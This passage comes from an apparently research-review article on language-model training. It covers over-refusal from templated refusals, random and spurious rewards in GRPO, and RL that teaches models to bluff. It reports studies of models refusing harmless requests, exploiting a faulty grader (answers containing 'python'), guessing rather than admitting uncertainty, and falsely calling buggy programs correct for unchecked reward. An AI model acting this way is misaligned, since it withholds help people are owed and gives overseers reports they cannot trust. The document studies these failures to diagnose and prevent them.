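| Stock refusal, then an explanation | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then an explanation | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then an explanation | 55% | 2% |
| Explanation with the stock refusal at the end | 60% | 4% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 6% |
| Explanation only, naming the requested action and its risk | 80% | 5% |

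The version with "Thank you for asking!" suggests that any fixed opening, even one unrelated to refusing, gives the model a short, predictable response that it can attach to a few alarming words. Without one, the model has to learn an explanation that depends more on what the person asked. Shaib and colleagues found a similar link between sentence templates and subjects, but here the repeated text is in the response.

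In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to responses to requests containing one chosen word, such as "shoot" or "steal". The resulting model answered fewer safe questions containing that word. For "shoot", the rate fell from 88% to 72%. The effect was less specific for "money". The four models whose stock refusals were tied to the other words also answered fewer safe questions about money, each falling from 60% to 42%. Each test had only 50 questions, so the smallest drop for a targeted word, six points for "kill", amounts to three answers.

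Fixed refusals are common in some released models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 unexplained refusals were identical, while newer models gave more varied refusals with reasons. If Kim and Kim's result holds at larger scale, this change should reduce over-refusal.

Individual words still affect whether recent models refuse. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that eight models had refused and replaced one influential word in each with a synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word with little influence changed the rate by at most two points, so the drop did not come merely from editing the prompt.

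In another test on one model, they added a single word, such as a slur or a sexual term, to the end of harmless prompts. Refusals rose by 37 points compared with adding a neutral word. This is weaker evidence of a reaction to surface wording than the synonym test, which kept the meaning the same, because in nearly all of these refusals the model treated the added word as part of the request. Neither test can show which training examples made the models sensitive to these words.

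### Ignorance and prohibition inside the model

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined whether six models represent why they refuse, which a model would not need to do if its refusals depended only on wording. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, one asked for something private or harmful, and two were similar prompts that the models could properly answer.

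For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues averaged the difference between the model's activations on the refused prompts and on their answerable counterparts. The two resulting directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. They differed most clearly in the final layers, where the safety direction was associated with words such as "illegal" and "privacy", and the knowledge direction with words such as "presently". Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

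The overlap was uneven. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals also classified 80–86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58–63% of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Adding either direction to the activations generally made models refuse more answerable prompts, although the size of the effect varied.

Training a model to refuse more for safety might therefore also make it say "I don't know" more often, but Son and colleagues did not test that. They kept only prompt sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended, so the distinction may be less clear in borderline cases. A model can also represent the difference between a harmful request and an unanswerable one without representing anything about the people who trained it.

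### What refusals reveal about the developer

An outsider can learn much about a developer's policy from what its model refuses. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) developed an automated way to map refused topics without access to the training data. They first tried it on Tülu 3 8B, whose developers had published its safety data. According to their abstract, they recovered 31 of the 36 topics in that data, although their breakdown by category adds up to 30.

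The maps differed between developers. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek trained further, refused questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The company Perplexity had retrained the DeepSeek model to remove this censorship. Its version answered such questions, but some refusals returned when Rager and colleagues ran it with its weights stored at lower precision. The retraining had apparently suppressed the earlier behaviour without removing it completely.

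A model might make the same inference about its developer during training, since the data includes many refusals and a great deal of text about companies and their policies. Its behaviour alone can't show whether it has done so. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models in 18 configurations to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. In 57.5% of cases, the models engaged with the reasons against the rule but declined to help. They may have had a habit of refusing any request to break a rule, or they may have learned that their developers want them to refuse such requests regardless of the reasons.

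A brief literature search found no direct test of whether models infer a developer's beliefs from the pattern of refusals. Such a test could use 200 invented medicines, half made from plants and half synthetic. Researchers would train a model on articles that describe all of them in equal detail. They would then fine-tune it on identically worded questions about 120 of the medicines, with ordinary answers for the synthetic ones and the same unexplained refusal for the plant-based ones. No document would mention what the developer thinks of plant medicines. A control model would be trained on the same number of refusals, but for medicines chosen at random.

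The remaining 80 medicines would help distinguish four things the model could have learned.

| What the model learned | Response to a new plant medicine | Confidence in facts about it | Its account of the developer's view | Effect of news that the developer now trusts plant medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To refuse certain names | Answers | Normal | No particular view | None |
| To refuse plant medicines | Refuses | Normal | No particular view | None |
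| That it knows little about plant medicines | Refuses | Low | No particular view | None |
| That the developer distrusts plant medicines | Refuses | Normal | Distrusts them | Refuses less often |

The model's account of the developer's view would be weak evidence on its own, because the model might work out an explanation for its refusals only when someone asks for one. To see how much a reader could infer from the refusals, researchers could put a sample of them in the prompt of a model without the refusal training and ask it the same question.

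The news about the developer is the more important test, because it would show whether the supposed belief affects the model's behavior. But the news might also reduce refusals by implying that answering is allowed. Researchers could check by attributing the same change of mind to a different company. If refusals fell just as much, the model would probably be responding to the reassurance regardless of its source.

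## Reward experiments with random and wrong rewards

Reward experiments change the grader instead of the training examples, and the most extreme version assigns rewards at random. In 2025, one model trained this way improved almost as much as it did with a real grader, although a model should learn nothing from random rewards.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. They kept the training questions the same and varied only the rule for giving a reward of 1 or 0. They then tested the model on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems.

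| Answers that earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that matched a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The performance of Llama 3 and OLMo2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse with the random and wrong rewards. Rewarding a random 0.1%, 30% or 70% of answers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B similar gains at different speeds, while rewarding none left it unchanged.

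Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote Python code in its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more. If both accuracies had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added only about 8 points to overall accuracy, so the model must also have become more accurate when it used code.

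### What a coin toss can tell a model

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that random rewards tell a model nothing about which answers are correct. Let R be the reward and C whether the answer is correct. If a fair coin decides R, independently of the question, the answer and everything earlier in training, then

P(R = 1 | C = correct) = P(R = 1 | C = wrong) = 1/2

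and knowing the reward doesn't change the odds that the answer was correct.

A second argument covers the whole training run. Suppose two copies of a model are trained with the same questions, coin tosses and other random draws, but different answer keys. One key has 2 + 2 = 4 and the other 2 + 2 = 5. Both copies write the same first answer, get the same reward and make the same update, so they are still identical at the second step. The same reasoning applies to every later step. They finish with the same weights, so the rewards can't have taught them anything about either key.

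The proof does not rule out other sources of information. The model can still learn from the questions and from its own answers, and an experimenter who uses the answer key to pick the best run also adds information. Picking one of 32 runs conveys at most 5 bits about the key, but even one bit can separate an excellent run from a failed one.

Random rewards still change the model, because GRPO makes the attempts that happen to be rewarded more likely and the others in their group less likely. If a fair coin flip decides each reward, swapping heads and tails would reverse every advantage, so the average policy gradient is zero. But any single run still changes the model, and the possible directions of change depend on what the model tends to write.

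### Wrong rewards that carry information

The proof doesn't cover the wrong labels in Shao and colleagues' experiment. They took these labels from the model's most common answers, so an attempt could earn the reward only by reaching a final answer that the model was already fairly likely to give. This may have encouraged useful behavior, such as finishing the solution, even though every label was wrong.

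Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors scale the learning signal by

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with a grader that reversed its verdict on 40% of the questions, and 75.9% after training with a grader that reversed none. At 50%, J is zero and the model did not learn.

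Errors that a model can trigger are much more damaging. In another study, the grader for a set of arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted any answer that contained "python". Final accuracy was 0.6%, compared to 85.6% with a correct grader. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

A fair coin also has a J of zero, so this formula can't explain the 21.4-point gain.

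### Clipping

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far training pushes a token's probability. With a typical setting, training stops pushing the probability up once it is 20% above its old value, or down once it is 20% below.

Clipping can favour tokens that were already likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which a probability can never reach, so clipping never blocks an upward push. The token can fall below its lower limit of 0.68, where clipping blocks further downward pushes. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so the effects of clipping in each direction roughly cancel.

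When Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the signal was typically at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. This comparison isn't decisive, because the larger part averages to zero, while a small, consistent correction could add up. Their runs without clipping are better evidence, because accuracy often rose in those runs and sometimes fell in runs with clipping.

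Mao and colleagues found similar evidence in an early set of experiments on another model, in which no token exceeded the clipping limits. Five of 15 runs with random rewards and groups of four attempts still gained more than 10 points. Clipping therefore isn't necessary for a gain, though it may influence which runs succeed.

### Memorised answers

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during pretraining and that random rewards helped it recall the answers. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

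They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. This comparison differed somewhat from the original because the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, traced the recall to layers 18–20 of the model, and could raise or lower its performance on contaminated tests by changing the strength of particular neurons. They partly assumed their conclusion, though, by treating any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorised. They also found small gains on LiveMathBench, which appeared on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They suggest that these gains came from better formatting or from abilities the model already had.

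MinervaMath fits this account poorly. Yan and colleagues saw some of the largest gains on it, but in Wu and colleagues' test Qwen completed only 0.37% of the benchmark's questions word for word. Either the completion test misses some memorised answers or much of that gain had another cause. Memorisation probably explains part of the MATH-500 result, but it can't explain the gains Mao and colleagues later found on problems that researchers generated themselves.

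### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that rewarding answers by coin toss helps strong models because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded. Suppose n of 16 attempts are correct. Before GRPO's final scaling, an accurate grader would give the correct attempts a total advantage of n(16 − n)/16. They calculate that a coin toss loses all of this advantage on average, so the loss is 4 when eight attempts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

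The loss is therefore the entire useful signal, and it's smaller for a strong model only because that model had less left to learn. The loss is also 1.75 when only two attempts are correct. Chen and colleagues add that rewarded wrong answers make up a smaller share of the loss in strong models. This may help explain why these models train more steadily, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

Their experiments suggest that a model's strength affects whether random rewards improve it. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, then collapsed at about step 150 in a run without clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't improve in the same way, although it may also have seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also stopped improving when the training questions were harder. These results don't rule out memorisation,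 because the Llama model's base model and its teacher both showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

Chen and colleagues also cite work by Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains partly to how researchers measured them.

### The same answers for two checkpoints

Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the answers a model trains on from the effect of the model itself. They used two of the checkpoints, or saved copies, that OLMo-2-7B's developers released from throughout its training. The first came from the end of pretraining on general text, and the second from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of mid-training on more selective data that included school maths problems.

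Each checkpoint wrote answers to 500 generated arithmetic problems. The researchers gave these answers random rewards and trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards. They repeated this 16 times and tested the trained checkpoints on 200 new problems.

| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Average after | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
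| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% |

Both checkpoints had the same number of lucky wrong answers, so answer quality can't explain why they responded differently. The difference between them is much smaller on average than in the best runs. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint gained more in six of the 16 pairs and less in nine. Only one of six planned statistical tests remained significant after correction, and it measured the size of the change regardless of direction.

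The scoring also understated the earlier checkpoint's ability. This checkpoint often solved a problem and then invented another, and the scoring program could take a number from the second problem as its answer. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the first invented question, the earlier checkpoint's starting accuracy was 41.5% instead of 2.5%. The later checkpoint's changed only from 13.5% to 14.5%, so the scoring problem can't explain its gains. With the corrected scoring, the later checkpoint's accuracy still rose to 38–39% on average, while the earlier one's fell to between 21% and 29%.

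### Questions made of random tokens

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a checkpoint from the end of mid-training on prompts with no real question. They kept the template, which told the model to solve a maths problem, show its reasoning and mark the final answer, but replaced the question with random tokens. In a second version, the whole prompt was random. They tested every model on real arithmetic problems. The checkpoint had scored 20.5% on these before the training.

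| Training prompts | Runs | Average after | Best run | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template and real maths questions | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Template and the same questions with shuffled words | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Template and unrelated exam questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Template and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
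| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

The best run with the template and random tokens reached 68.5%, but accuracy fell on average across these runs. Without the template, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every check. The clearest difference is that accuracy changed by more than 10 points, up or down, in half of the runs with the template and in none of the runs without it. Four runs with the template made large gains and none without it did, but that difference could easily be chance.

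When Mao and colleagues removed the template from the random prompts, they also excluded digits and words such as "answer" and "solve" from the random tokens. The comparison therefore shows that some hint of the task matters, but not that the instruction alone was responsible.

Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly, ending between 0% and 91.5% with the template and between 43% and 51% without it. Llama-3.1-8B reached 64% in its best run with the template, but its average fell from 25.5% to 16.6%.

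### Three stages of training response

Mao and colleagues then trained each of 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints on real arithmetic questions, four times with true rewards and eight times with random ones. They describe three stages. A dormant model improves with neither reward, a receptive model improves only with true rewards, and an "autodidactic" model can improve with either.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Average after true rewards | Average after random rewards | Best run with random rewards |
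|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | 2.5% | 82.0% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 99.4% | 40.3% | 77.5% |
| 13 billion tokens into mid-training | 19.0% | 99.4% | 7.3% | 20.0% |

The first two stages are clear, and they also show that a model's current score poorly predicts how well it will learn. Two checkpoints from early in pretraining both started at 3.5%, but their best runs with true rewards ended at 8.5% and 55%.

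The third stage is much less stable, as the last row suggests. Across all 12 mid-training checkpoints, the 96 runs with random rewards raised average accuracy only from 18.5% to 22.2%. Of these runs, 15 ended at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 pretraining runs with random rewards. Another 20 reached 50% but later fell back below it. With true rewards, 45 of 48 mid-training runs ended above 90%. "Autodidactic" therefore describes what occasionally happens in mid-training, since the model learned very little in a typical run with random rewards.

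The successful runs had not learned the requested answer format either. When Mao and colleagues counted only answers on a properly marked line, all 15 runs fell below 50% and most scored zero.

### What the template, the reward and the model contributed

The template gave the models a task, which influenced what they wrote and therefore which habits the random rewards could strengthen or weaken. Mao and colleagues cite a related result from Clay and colleagues, who found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the prompts were maths questions, but hardly helped when the prompts came from ordinary conversations.

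A template can also make a model look worse before training than it is. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 with its official chat template than without one, and that much of the apparent gain from RL only recovered the score it had without the template. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original experiments, changing the prompt alone raised the model's score by 19.4 points, almost as much as random rewards had. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers shouldn't credit RL with improving a model's reasoning unless it at least beats better prompting, which requires no training.

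Random rewards kept changing the model, but in no consistent direction, so they could undo progress as easily as create it. Mao and colleagues gave five runs true rewards for 50 steps and random ones for the next 450. Two of these runs reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100 but ended at 1% and 3%.

The ability to solve the problems must have come mostly from earlier training, since neither a coin flip nor a string of random tokens contains any arithmetic. OLMo-2 showed large gains from random rewards only after mid-training had begun, and the mid-training data included similar problems. It's still unclear what changes inside a model when a run succeeds. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model may begin to combine skills it already has, or may only get better at producing answers it could already find.

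A behaviour that appears during RL may therefore depend little on what the grader rewarded. To show that the grader's rewards caused it, experimenters need to compare against training with random rewards, as experiments on bluffing did, and do enough runs to compare average results as well as the best ones.

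## Reward experiments in which only one answer is checked

A grader that makes no mistakes can still reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that "I don't know" is never the best response under this kind of scoring, however unsure the model is. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give it some credit, but possibly less than it gives an answer with factual errors.

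If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, a model with probability q of being right scores q − L(1 − q) on average by guessing. This is above zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t).

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know 60 of the answers and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. On those 40, one model guesses and the other says "I don't know".

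| Points lost per error | Confidence needed to answer | Average score of the guesser | Score of the abstainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 72 | 60 |
| 0.25 | Above 20% | 65 | 60 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 44 | 60 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −12 | 60 |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports results from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of them correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but if each error lost a point, GPT-5-mini would lead by about 51 points per 100 questions. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, so it had earlier declined some questions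 it could get right.

Stating a penalty didn't make models cautious enough. When the prompt described scoring equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, four leading models of the time all scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### Training with an error penalty

A single penalty trains a model for a single confidence threshold. Developers could instead state a confidence target in each prompt and set the penalty to match, so that one model learns to answer more or less cautiously as asked. When a model was trained this way with Explicit Risk Thresholding, its error rate hardly changed with the target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, attribute this to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

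Suppose a group of eight attempts contains four wrong answers and four "I don't know" responses. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the rewards are −1 and 0, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the penalty is 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the advantages are the same. The size of the penalty affects training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" responses, and such groups were rare.

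He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down all the rewards at high targets, which keeps large penalties from dominating training and leaves the threshold unchanged. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model went from declining about 19% of questions to declining about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, although its accuracy at the highest setting was still below the intended 90%.

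A reward can also encourage a model to state its confidence truthfully. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) constructs such rewards by combining the penalties for many thresholds. One reward that fits its formula is 2c − c² for a right answer given with confidence c, and −c² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2qc − c², which is highest when c equals q.

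### A verdict nobody can check

All of these rewards depend on a grader that can tell right answers from wrong ones, but for some questions the grader can check only one of the possible answers. Tests can prove that a program has a bug, for example, but not that it has none. Gupta and Joshi survey one study in which an automated attacker was run on coding tasks sampled from a widely used benchmark. For 28.5% of the tasks, it found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests.

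*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what RL teaches a model when only one of its two possible answers is checked. The model sees a Python function and its specification. If it calls the function correct, it receives a reward of b without any check. If it calls the function buggy, it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function supposedly fails. It then receives a reward of r if the counterexample works and nothing if it doesn't.

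In one item, the function should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, a + (n − 1)d, but the researchers changed the 1 to a 2. For the input a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the altered function returns 7 instead of 9, so this input is a valid counterexample. A model that called the altered function correct would be bluffing, but it would still receive the reward b. The researchers could have caught such bluffs with hidden tests, but they deliberately ran none so that each altered program would stand in for one whose bug the tests miss.

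Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that are valid before RL. On a buggy program, a bluff always pays b and an honest attempt pays pr on average. Suppose k of the n answers in a GRPO group are bluffs. The group's average reward is then (kb + (n − k)pr)/n, and subtracting it from each payoff gives the average advantages:

Bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

Honest attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

In any group with both kinds of answer, training on average favours honesty if pr is greater than b and bluffing if pr is less than b. The baseline prediction is therefore that honesty survives when pr/b is above 1. Both this calculation and the experiments leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it would move the threshold.

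Suppose p = 0.7 and b = 0.8. If the reward for a valid counterexample is r = 1, an honest attempt receives 0.7 on average and the ratio is 0.875, so the model should learn to bluff. If r = 1.2, the average rises to 0.84 and the ratio to 1.05, so the model should remain honest. In a group of four bluffs and four honest attempts, each bluff has an average advantage of +0.05 when r = 1 and −0.02 when r = 1.2. The break-even value of r is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14.

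The error penalties described earlier are a special case. Adding L to every score turns 1, 0 and −L into 1 + L, L and 0 without changing the advantages. "I don't know" is then the answer that is always rewarded, with b = L and r = 1 + L, and pr/b exceeds 1 exactly when p exceeds L/(1 + L).

### Where honesty collapsed

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on two code models, on school maths with an error penalty, and on logic puzzles written in Datalog, a simple rule language. In the puzzles, the model had to say whether a goal follows from some facts and rules. It received a reward of b for answering "It follows", even without a valid proof, and a reward of r for answering "It doesn't follow", but only if it gave a complete list of everything that does follow.

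Honesty was the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy or, for puzzles, the share of underivable goals that it called underivable. In maths, honesty was the share of problems that the model answered. A run counted as surviving if honesty was at least 60% at the end and as collapsed if it was 20% or less.

| Task and starting model | p | Highest pr/b at which every run collapsed | Lowest pr/b at which every run survived |
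|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Two-step puzzles, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Three-step puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Three-step puzzles, after extra training | 0.77 | None collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School maths | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, but honesty did not always survive intact. In three code runs at ratios of 1.25 and 1.6, the models ended up calling only 39% to 58% of buggy programs buggy. The evidence is also limited, because the models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps. Most of the limits in the table come from a single run, and the researchers ran each code setting only once.

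The maths runs also show that a model may not learn a separate threshold for each question. In theory, a higher penalty makes it decline the problems it is likely to get wrong and keep answering the rest. With a penalty of about 9.4, four times the predicted threshold, both runs ended up declining at least 99% of the problems, including every one that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. With a penalty of about 2.9, the model was somewhat selective. It still answered 94% of the problems, declining 11% of those it had previously solved at most five times in eight and 1% of the others.

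Bottman and Oblomkov relate this to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), which derives a similar collapse and observes that it makes models stop answering questions they can still solve. A milder incentive may avoid the problem. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

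### Random pay as a control

In some cases the model stayed honest at ratios slightly below 1, probably because p is only the starting success rate. The checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at making them during training. In the code task, if p = 0.7, b = 0.8 and r = 1, honest attempts would earn more reward on average than bluffs once the success rate passed 0.8. The race in the paper's title is between this improvement and the spread of bluffs, which crowd out attempts during training. If the attempts disappear first, every answer to a buggy program gets the same reward, b, and the model learns nothing more from those answers.

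To test this explanation, the researchers ran a control that gave the honest verdict a reward of r with probability p, whether or not the supporting evidence was valid. The average reward initially matched the checker's, but improving the evidence did not increase the reward.

On two-step puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty in all four checked runs fell to lows of between 6% and 48%, then recovered to 68–85%. In all four random-pay runs, honesty ended at 1% or less. The checked models' success rate had risen from 0.77 to 0.86–0.87, which put the current ratio at 1.06–1.07. Most of the rise in success rate was real improvement. In the last steps of training, the checked models' attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than the original model's, and only about one of those points came from choosing easier puzzles.

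In nine matched pairs of runs with a ratio below 1, all nine runs rewarded at random collapsed. Of the nine checked runs, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. The check made recovery possible only close to the threshold. At a ratio of 0.80, all the checked puzzle runs collapsed too.

In the two runs that tested random rewards above the threshold, the models also stayed honest. At a ratio of 3, a model trained with random rewards gave the honest verdict on every test puzzle where it was right, but its supporting lists were valid no more often than before. A large enough reward can therefore keep a model giving a verdict without making it better at justifying that verdict.

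Bottman and Oblomkov also built a simulation of the race and recorded its predictions for the three-step puzzles at a ratio of 0.92 before those runs had finished. It predicted that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of surviving, and none of the three did. The checked runs still ended 20–47% honest, compared with 0–0.2% for runs with random reward, so the check did increase honesty.

### When the unchecked verdict is right

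The baseline rule considers only buggy programs, but half of the programs in the code task are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer and pays b, while "buggy" pays nothing. Training therefore pushes the model towards "correct" on these programs, and because it uses the same weights for all programs, some of that push carries over to buggy ones. With this correction, a training step on average makes the model more honest when

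p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × W_correct/W_buggy

Here s measures how strongly an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on other buggy programs. Each W is the sum of h(1 − h) over all programs of that kind, where h is the probability that the model outputs "buggy" for a program. A program with h = 0.5 adds 0.25, and one that always gets the same verdict adds nothing. The success rate p̃ is p weighted by the same h(1 − h), so it mostly reflects programs on which the model's verdict varies.

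For the Qwen coder, s was 0.89 and the ratio of the two sums was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. In the example with p = 0.7 and b = 0.8, if p̃ is also 0.7, a κ of 0.9 would mean that the reward needed for honesty to improve from the first step is about 2.17 instead of about 1.14.

The correction is temporary because W_correct shrinks and κ falls towards zero as the model settles on "correct" for the correct programs. With a ratio a little above 1, the model should therefore become less honest at first and recover later, if it still makes some honest attempts. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the coder called buggy fell from 66% to 0% by step 30, then rose to 39% by step 100, when training stopped. It is unclear whether the coder would have recovered fully.

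Removing the correct programs from training should remove the dip. In the one run without them, the coder labeled 92% of buggy programs as buggy after 10 steps and all of them after 20, but by step 30 it also labeled every correct program as buggy.

The influence also works in the other direction. If the reward for a counterexample is too high, training on buggy programs makes the model more likely to treat correct ones as buggy. From measurements before RL, the researchers predicted that this effect would start to outweigh the effect of training on correct programs at a reward ratio of about 2.2.

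| pr/b | Coder: buggy programs called buggy | Coder: correct programs called correct | Phi: buggy programs called buggy | Phi: correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the coder called only 45% of correct programs correct, and Phi only 52%. The honesty measure looks excellent at this ratio because it ignores correct programs. Since the test had equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, the coder judged about 69% of all programs correctly, down from 73% before RL. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a similar result from another study, in which training a model to be less sycophantic raised the share of true statements it called false from 38.5% to 51.5%.

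### Paying generously first

Developers may not want to keep giving a much larger reward for one verdict, and the race suggests a safe way to reduce it. They would first train with a check and with r/b well above 1, so that the model gets better at honest attempts and settles on the unchecked answer where that answer is right. They can lower r once the model's current success rate, multiplied by the new r/b, exceeds 1. With b = 0.8, for instance, they could lower r to 1 once more than 80% of the model's counterexamples are valid.

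Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on the three-step puzzles. For the first 200 steps, they rewarded only verdicts with valid evidence, which raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to a second reward, which had a ratio of 0.92 for the original model but 1.07 for the improved one. In three runs of 160 steps from the improved model, honesty never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%. When the original model trained with the second reward from the start, honesty fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. The three successful runs all started from the same improved model, so they are not independent tests of the whole schedule. That model had also had 200 more steps of training than the original.

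In a single run on two-step puzzles, a model that trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 stayed 89–99% honest after the ratio fell to 0.95. When the first phase used random rewards instead, the success rate didn't improve, and honesty fell to 29% after the ratio was lowered, then recovered to 83%. Both runs used a real checker in the second phase. The check in the first phase therefore seems to have prevented the drop in honesty, although the model trained on random rewards recovered without it.

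### What a bluffing model still represents

A model that calls every program correct may have lost the ability to recognise bugs, or it may still recognise them and answer "correct" anyway. Bottman and Oblomkov investigated this on the two-step puzzles. Before RL, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the goal followed from the rules. The probe was 99% accurate. They then applied it, unchanged, to ten models whose honesty had collapsed.

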